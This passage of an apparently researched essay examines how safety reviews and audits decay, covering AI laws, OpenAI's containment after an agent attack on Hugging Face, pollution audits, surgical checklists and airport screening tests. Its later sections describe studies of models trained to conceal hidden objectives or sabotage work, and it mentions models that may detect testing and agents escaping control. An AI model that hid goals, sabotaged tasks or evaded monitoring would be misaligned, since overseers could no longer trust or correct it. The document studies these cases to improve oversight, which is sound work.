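| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access for frontier training |
| Staff use | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| Public release | Protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The company had learnt from the Hugging Face attack that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

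These reviews correct the trigger, because OpenAI can no longer give a model to its staff without one. They do less to make the tests valid. Running an outgrown test three months earlier does not make it more informative, and a model can suspect at any stage that it is being tested. Developers may also keep changing a model after an early review. METR's September assessment covered an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, so its findings apply to the released model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

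The people who decide whether staff can use a model may be eager to use it themselves, particularly if it would speed up their research. Customers and journalists may notice when a company delays a public release, but they mostly can't see when it delays giving a model to its own researchers or skips the review. OpenAI could make the new step easier to judge by publishing how many models it has held back from its staff and for how long.

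## Enforcement from outside: laws, auditors and courts

A company that skips the review of an internal model can usually keep that secret unless an outsider can demand its records. Several governments used such powers on AI companies in 2026. Outsiders can improve the evidence a reviewer sees, protect the reviewer, or attach consequences to the verdict, but their checks can become formalities too. The best evidence on how that happens and how to reverse it comes from an experiment on pollution audits in India.

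### Auditing the auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and take measurements. An audit firm could stay with a plant for at most three years in a row, and the state could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

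Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

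The engineers also rechecked some plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Particulate readings just under the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
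|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, reports this as a 28% fall. The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings to limit the influence of extreme values, the effect shrank by almost half and was barely statistically significant.

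Honest audits probably worked because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about a tenth of the plants, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The new system raised *d* in the harm formula, and the regulator already provided a reasonable *a*.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The package also did not reduce disuse. About three in ten plants filed no audit under either system, some because they disputed that they were required to.

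In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state, using software so that neither officials nor plants can choose who audits a plant. J-PAL gives no later figures on accuracy, so it is unclear whether the auditors have stayed honest without researchers checking on them.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law aimed directly at the safety of the most advanced AI models. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than a set amount of computing power. The table is based on the law's text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

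| Duty | Deadline | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Review at least once a year | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Publish any material change, with reasons | Within 30 days | Whether to make the change |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments for a new model | By the model's release | How to test, and whether outsiders take part |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The schedule and the method |
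| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Whether an event meets the legal definition |

These duties cover procedure. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and does not specify which safeguards it needs. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the company does not have to use any. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits.

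Two duties come closer to being substantive requirements. A large developer must follow its own framework, though this duty is only as demanding as the framework itself. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and made assessments of internal use confidential.

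The amendments also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Losing control of a model now counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53 unless the models had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

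The law does more to protect reviewers. A developer may not punish staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from such a risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This could reassure the OpenAI staff who, according to three dismissed researchers, had become afraid to raise concerns. The protection doesn't cover contractors, and it is less help to someone with a vague worry about a rushed test.

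### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's model. Governor Hochul's office said at the signing that companies would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers. A permanent office could develop the expertise to question a company's evidence, which an attorney general's staff might otherwise have to acquire during each case.

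The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, explains that developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, which leaves them less freedom over its contents than California's law does. The fines are also much larger, with a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

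European duties can still lose much of their force in practice. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Each exception is sensible, but OpenAI will usually be the first to judge whether one applies. The AI Office would have to question some of those judgements to keep the six-monthly decision from becoming routine.

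### A reason to promise less

Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make fewer. Suppose a company releases 12 models a year and its framework promises an outside test of each. It misses one test in ten, and the attorney general wins the maximum fine of $1 million for half of these breaches. The promise then costs the company an average of $600,000 a year (12 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million). If the framework instead says the company "may" arrange outside tests, it can skip all 12 without a breach.

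A large AI company can easily afford a $600,000 fine, so the fine alone would rarely change how it words its promises. But breaking a promise also brings bad publicity and a risk that the state will demand internal documents. The lawyers who check the wording are responsible for avoiding these consequences, and they may get little credit for an ambitious promise that the company keeps.

Vague wording was common before the fines existed, however. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. They also note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Vague wording adds to that uncertainty, because a court can hardly fine a company for failing to do something it only said it might do.

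The same rule makes it harder for companies to withdraw a promise quietly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders could not easily tell such weakening from sensible revision without a record of changes and reasons, which SB 53 now requires. The requirement does not ensure that the reasons are good, but staff, journalists and rival companies can judge them.

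A law that required the same safeguards of every developer would largely answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within one country. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for such rules. SB 53 instead holds each company to the commitments it wrote for itself, so the most careful company has the most promises that the state could fine it for breaking.

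### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a compliance document separate from their better-known safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. The company still uses its Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, including where its practices go further than the law requires.

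The compliance document is less strict in places. Unlike the 2025 Preparedness Framework, it has no rule for halting development of a Critical model. It says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It applies to internal models only in some cases, and it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

It does contain some firm commitments. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the level the company judges acceptable. It will publish the reasons for material changes within 30 days and present them to the board's Safety and Security Committee. One security measure is specific enough to check against events. The document, published about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, says that models run in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to outside networks.

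OpenAI names the new document as its framework under SB 53. If a court agrees that only this document counts, the company could depart from its Preparedness Framework without being fined for breaking its own framework. But the law defines a framework broadly, as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition too, so an attorney general could argue that both documents count. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents.

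Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic meets its statutory obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Because the two documents are separate, SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to explain why it dropped the pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law therefore does the least to stop companies from quietly dropping voluntary promises that go beyond its requirements, which are the easiest promises to drop.

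There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. Companies can revise a voluntary policy quickly and use it to test stricter rules, which they might not risk if every test could bring a fine. The legal document sets a minimum that remains if a company weakens its voluntary policy. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the information California and the EU expect from companies. If Anthropic stopped publishing them, California would still receive summaries, but the public would not see those about internal use.

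The minimum is useful only if officials check whether companies meet it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. Until then, the state will have more documents than it can properly check.

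### Federal action without published standards

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the federal government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that, in practice, companies now need permission.

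The order against Anthropic had the kind of immediate consequence that SB 53 lacks. By comparison, the European Ombudsman could only recommend that the Commission change its shortcuts, and American courts now largely defer to agencies on what an environmental review should cover.

However, the federal arrangement is hard to assess as a safety review. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials spend the 30 days testing for dangerous abilities or reading the company's own summary. Without published criteria, officials could also hold back a model for reasons unrelated to safety, or approve one because the administration favoured its developer.

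The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has a narrower power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission's power covers public claims in any document, so a company cannot avoid it by leaving ambitious promises out of its compliance framework. But the commission judges deception by whether a claim misleads consumers, so a company can pass that test by claiming less.

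### Outside auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

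Outside auditors would fill a gap. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies and gave seven of them zero for internal audit, and SB 53 does not require an external one. However, if the companies choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's before the experiment. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so the first contracts may let the company define what the auditors examine.

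The White House could borrow from the Gujarat reforms. It could approve a list of auditors, assign them to companies at random and pay them from a fund that all six companies pay into. A second team could repeat some of the tests without warning. If the two teams disagreed, officials would know which auditor to question.

Copying the whole system for AI would be difficult. Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms to work with in the first year, and a second pollution reading taken ten days later with the same equipment is a fair check on the first. Few organisations can test an advanced AI model well, and two competent teams may get different results because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. Companies will also hesitate to give a randomly chosen firm access to their most valuable secrets. Paying auditors from a common fund avoids these difficulties, so companies could start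 with that.

Even with better audits, someone would still have to act on the findings. Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a plant, but the accord is voluntary. An auditor's report to a company's own executives might have no more effect than the warnings about Archegos had at Credit Suisse.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California does not appear to have fined any company under SB 53 by early December 2026, but it has sued OpenAI, mainly under older laws. The state began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that also demanded answers.

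California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It alleges that the company assured the public its tests were strictly controlled while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

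The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. The older laws also let the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 provides only for fines when a company violates its own framework, and OpenAI might rather pay a fine than delay a release.

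The suit has already revealed information that OpenAI had not volunteered in its framework. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure may include many trivial cases, and a company with good monitoring will find more incidents than one with poor monitoring. If courts treat a long list of incidents mainly as proof of carelessness, other companies will have a reason to monitor less or define incidents more narrowly. They would have less reason to do so if the law punished hiding an incident more severely than having one.

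From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The legal definition of such an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the report could show no incidents even if a company lost control of its agents dozens of times that year.

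## Testing and repairing a review from inside

An organisation can test whether its own reviews work by watching people carry them out, instead of reading the records, or by planting faults to see whether anyone notices. Hospitals and airports have the most experience with these methods, and Anthropic has begun to test its own audits in a similar way.

### Recording what people do

Audio recording is the cheapest way to observe how teams use a surgical checklist. Salgado, Barber and Danic recorded teams at an American hospital and scored each recording on a standard form (*Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording*, 2019). Teams carried out the checklist accurately 73.6% of the time, although an earlier figure for compliance was 97.6%.

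Scores for single items are more useful for deciding what to repair. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017) reports that teams confirmed the procedure against the consent form in 69% of the recorded cases, but asked in only 43% whether the instrument and sponge counts were complete. The room was properly quiet for the last part of the checklist in 20% of cases, so a manager could start by reducing noise. Turley and Brindle's *Mining the Gap* (2026) similarly recommends using the difference between reported and observed performance to decide what a team should work on.

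A microphone misses gestures and silent checks, and a low score may include operations where an item did not apply. Recording also changes what people do. *Audio-video recording during laparoscopic surgery reduces irrelevant conversation between surgeons* describes a Swedish hospital where an observer timed surgeons' small talk for three weeks without microphones and three weeks with them. The surgeons chatted less when they wore microphones. Occasional recordings will therefore tend to make a team look better than it usually is. A hospital that records every operation largely avoids this problem, because being recorded is then part of the team's normal work.

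Long Island Jewish Medical Center in New York came close to that in 2013 and 2014, when it put cameras in all 23 rooms of its main surgical suite. Its own spot checks had shown nearly perfect compliance, yet serious errors continued. Off-site auditors looked at the video every two minutes. A team passed if the surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist read from the checklist at the right moment, paid attention and took at least a minimum time. After two months of measurement and a month of retraining, researchers randomly chose which rooms would get feedback. Display boards showed those rooms' results, and staff got texts such as "time out failed" so a team could repeat the step properly.

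| Share of operations that passed | Before | Rooms without feedback | Rooms with feedback | Later, feedback in all rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 25% | 40% | 64% | 91% |
| Time-out | 16% | 63% | 84% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 32% | 51% | 68% | 84% |

Patient Safety Solutions' *Is Your Surgical Safety Checklist Working?* (2024) gives the effect of feedback as odds ratios: 2.75 for the sign-in, 3.37 for the time-out and 2.4 for the sign-out. These sound larger than they are. Odds are the number of passes for each failure, which was about 5.4 for time-outs with feedback and 1.7 without. The pass rate itself was only about a third higher. (The study also gives a rate of 77% for time-outs without feedback, but only 63% fits the odds ratio.)

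The auditors watched video without sound, so a team could skip half the items and still pass if it stood attentively around the checklist for long enough. Staff also moved between the two groups of rooms, which probably made feedback look less effective than it was. The last phase lasted only two months, and the company that sells the auditing service paid for the study. Still, the random assignment makes this better evidence than most attempts to repair a checklist offer. The service cost $40 per room per day after set-up. Staff accepted it partly because the hospital blurred and deleted the video and scored teams instead of individuals.

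The speed of feedback may explain much of the effect. At the Austrian hospital where Sendlhofer and colleagues had observers write a report on each audit day, compliance did not improve significantly from 2015 to 2016. Paterson, McKie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 studies of staff's experiences in *Barriers and facilitators associated with the implementation of surgical safety checklists* and listed timely audit and feedback among the things that help. A hospital without cameras can ask colleagues to observe one another and comment immediately. Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in Switzerland in *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*.

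Document reviews offer less to film, but an organisation can record the meeting and check whether each reviewer opened the file before signing. That check alone would have exposed the reviewers who signed off the Nimrod aircraft's safety case without reading it.

### Planting faults at checkpoints

A team can perform every step of a review and still miss a serious fault. Planting known faults measures *d*, the chance that a review finds a fault, much more directly than checking whether the team performed each step.

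The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening in the United States, plants faults in two ways. Software adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags, and undercover testers carry prohibited items through checkpoints. The pictures also make targets less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect. After analysing several months of results, the TSA concluded in 2017 that the pictures kept screeners alert but were little help in designing training.

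Checkpoints failed about 80% of the time in one round of undercover tests by government investigators, an unnamed ABC News source estimated (Fortune, 2017). After an earlier round, the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the failures had not surprised the TSA because its own tests had produced similar results (Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*).

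An organisation that runs its own tests can also make them too easy. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that in 2015 the TSA found one of its undercover programmes unreliable, with pass rates that probably overstated screeners' performance. The TSA hired a contractor to run independent tests as a check. Defense Daily describes TSA officials warning airport staff about an undercover test by the inspector general and giving them the testers' methods and a description of one tester. Whoever plants the faults should therefore not answer to the people being tested, and should tell as few others as possible about the test.

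### What six out of ten means

Suppose a company plants ten serious faults in documents over a year and its reviewers find six. The best estimate of *d* is 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.88. If *d* were below 0.26, the chance of finding six or more would be under 2.5%, and if it were above 0.88, the chance of finding six or fewer would be under 2.5%.

That range includes both the working review (*d* = 0.8) and the hollow one (*d* = 0.3) from the earlier example. The working review would find exactly six of ten about 9% of the time and the hollow one about 4% of the time, so finding six is only weak evidence that a review works. If reviewers found 60 of 100, the range would narrow to 0.50–0.70.

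Real tests can also be too small to give a precise rate. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes 27 attempts to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into federal buildings. Guards found the item 14 times, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 32% to 71%. The result is more convincing because the guards' own agency found about the same rate in nearly 500 tests from 2020 to 2023.

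The calculation treats each planted fault as a separate trial. Ten faults in one document are closer to a single trial, since a reviewer who skims it may miss them all. To get more trials, a company with few reviews a year could add copies of old documents, some with planted faults, to its reviewers' normal work.

Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones. Somebody had to think of the fault to plant it, and it has to be clear enough for a grader to judge whether the reviewer found it. In real documents the fault may be an omission, like BP's worst-case spill estimate, which was in another office's file. If half of all real faults are of kinds that nobody thinks to plant, and reviewers find 60% of the familiar kinds but 20% of the others, the true *d* is 0.4. Some planted faults are harder to find than real ones, for instance when the tester hides them carefully. The score is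 therefore more reliable for comparing one year with the next, using faults of similar difficulty, than for estimating how many real faults get through.

### Models with planted goals

AI researchers can plant a fault in the model itself. In 2025 Anthropic ran what VentureBeat calls a "blind auditing game", in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it when asked directly. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them could examine its weights and some of its training data. Building the model took months, so a company could hardly repeat the whole exercise before every release.

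Automation makes such tests cheaper but has so far been a weak substitute for people. One automated investigator found the hidden objective in only 13% of its attempts, and it often failed because it had settled on an early guess. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation. Their automated investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation, and 58% with the best extra tool. Both figures are generous because the investigator had ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

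The way researchers planted the behaviour affected success even more than the tool did. The investigator with the best tool succeeded on about 85% of its attempts with models that had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it. The overall average implies a rate of about 31% for models that had learnt from sample conversations. A company that tested its auditors only on models trained with documents would greatly overestimate their ability.

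Other tools failed even when they produced good evidence, because the investigator did not use them enough or could not pick out the relevant results. More evidence will not raise *d* much if the reviewer cannot interpret it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and included two harmless versions. Without the harmless ones, an auditor could have scored perfectly by accusing every model. An automated agent tested all five with about 700 instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five correctly.

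The agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. A seeded test is most useful when it identifies the step to repair, as this one did: a person has to read the most suspicious conversations as well as the summary. The harmless models were more erratic than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with the released model.

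Finding three out of three is encouraging, but by the same calculation as before, it is compatible with a *d* as low as 0.29. Bowman also knew he was looking for saboteurs, and these had not been trained to hide. The result is therefore only weak evidence about models that make their sabotage look like honest mistakes or behave well whenever they suspect an audit. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and suggest building harder saboteurs to test them.

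### Removing checks that do no work

After a failed test, managers often add another check. Safety researchers call procedures, documents and roles *safety clutter* if they exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Clutter builds up when people duplicate a check, apply a rule far beyond the problem that prompted it, or specify a task in needless detail. It takes time from useful checks, and staff learn from it to comply only on the surface.

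AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), an article from Australia's professional body for workplace safety, describes how unnecessary safety practices accumulate on building sites. Companies found it easy to add requirements after an accident and hard to remove them. Some practices continued out of habit after the work had changed. Others relied on mistaken assumptions, such as that the total number of recorded injuries reliably indicates the risk of serious ones.

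A manager can begin by asking which fault each requirement should catch and whether another check already catches it. Paterson and colleagues found that people were discouraged from using the surgical checklist when it duplicated existing safety processes, while being allowed to adapt it locally encouraged them to use it.

The number of faults a check has caught recently is a poor guide to whether it is worth keeping. Suppose a checklist item catches a fatal error once in every 1,000 operations. At a hospital that performs 500 operations a year, the item will catch nothing in about 61% of years, and the hospital could easily discard it as clutter. A better test is to stage that error in simulated operations, with and without the item, and see whether teams notice the error.

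Another remedy is an expiry date: the requirement lapses on a set day unless someone shows that it is still useful. This works for a weekly form that nobody reads, but it is dangerous for a safeguard against a rare disaster, which may lapse simply because its owner was busy or because nothing has gone wrong lately. A safer version sets a date by which a named person must decide whether to keep the rule, and leaves it in force until they do.

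A review of the rules can also follow an event instead of a date. In March 2025 Anthropic committed to re-examining its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. This should produce a review when there is something new to consider, but a company that delays the upgrade also delays the review.

### Following up afterwards

An organisation needs to know what happened after earlier reviews to decide which checks to keep. Many do not find out, even when a rule requires it. TSA policy required airports to submit their screeners' results on the planted X-ray images, but GAO found the data incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014. TSA also did not track whether airports acted on recommendations from its undercover tests.

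The missing data was fairly easy to fix once somebody looked for it. By October 2016 the TSA was sending its regional offices a monthly list of airports that had not reported. Of the four airports on one region's list, three supplied their data and the fourth had too few passengers to produce any. Acting on the test results was harder. According to HSToday, GAO later found that the undercover tests had improved but that a new process for fixing the weaknesses they revealed had not fully worked. In 2025 the agency that oversees guards at federal buildings accepted GAO's recommendations for making better use of its tests, but all of them were still open in May 2026.

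CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a worse failure. In November 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported on undercover tests at airports. Investigators had questioned whether scanners could detect threats in shoes, which passengers no longer had to take off. The department had classified a key finding so strictly that only 13 people could see it, and the TSA's leaders were not among them. A written response was due within 90 days, but nearly five months later the inspector general had received none. The former secretary, Kristi Noem, had testified that the department had already carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general had seen no evidence of this.

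Auditors and journalists choose such cases because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often organisations neglect follow-up reviews. They do show the value of a deadline for a written answer. The TSA did not respond as the 90-day rule required, but the rule let the inspector general demonstrate that failure.

### Protecting people who object

Staff who object to a decision rarely have the standing of an inspector general. Paterson and colleagues found that the main barrier to using the surgical checklist was the attitude of senior doctors, particularly the lead surgeon. One person they quote remembered surgeons dismissing the checklist and walking away.

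An organisation can require a named decision-maker to answer each serious objection in writing before the risky step goes ahead. The answer should give reasons and state what evidence would change the decision. At Credit Suisse, a written answer with a date would have been easier to check than the vague assurances from the team monitoring Archegos. Decision-makers may still start giving stock replies, so someone outside the project should read a sample of the answers.

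The manager who writes the answer may be the one who wants to proceed, so staff also need a way to report concerns to someone else. In February 2026 Anthropic updated its internal policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published the update in March. The new version adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help people who notice something odd but aren't sure enough to accuse a colleague.

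A published policy shows that a reporting channel exists, but staff may not trust it. An absence of reports could mean that there are no breaches or that people fear for their jobs. A company could test the channel by having an employee submit a realistic concern, with the board's prior agreement, and checking how long the answer takes and whether the employee's name leaks.

### What to log

Most of these methods need only a few records, provided somebody keeps them consistently.

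| Record | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews due and reviews done | Skipped reviews | No information about quality |
| Exceptions granted, by whom and why | Exceptions becoming routine | People may reclassify a case to avoid needing one |
| Decisions stopped, delayed or altered | Whether findings have consequences | Omits faults that people fix before the review |
| Planted faults found, and the number planted | Whether reviewers are still looking | Real faults may be harder to find |
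| Time allowed for each review | Growing haste | A long review can still be careless |

The number of reviews due should come from a source outside the review's own files, such as the operating schedule or the list of model releases. Otherwise, a skipped review will be missing from both the number due and the number completed.

Managers are most likely to misread the third row, because a low rejection rate can mean either good proposals or a weak review. Suppose two organisations each review 10,000 proposals and stop 36. In the first, 50 proposals have a serious fault, reviewers find 40 of them, and managers stop 36 of those. In the second, 200 have a serious fault, reviewers find only 60, and managers again stop 36. The rejection rate is 0.36% in both, but 14 seriously flawed proposals go ahead in the first organisation and 164 in the second. If each organisation planted 20 faults, reviewers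 would find about 16 in the first and about six in the second.
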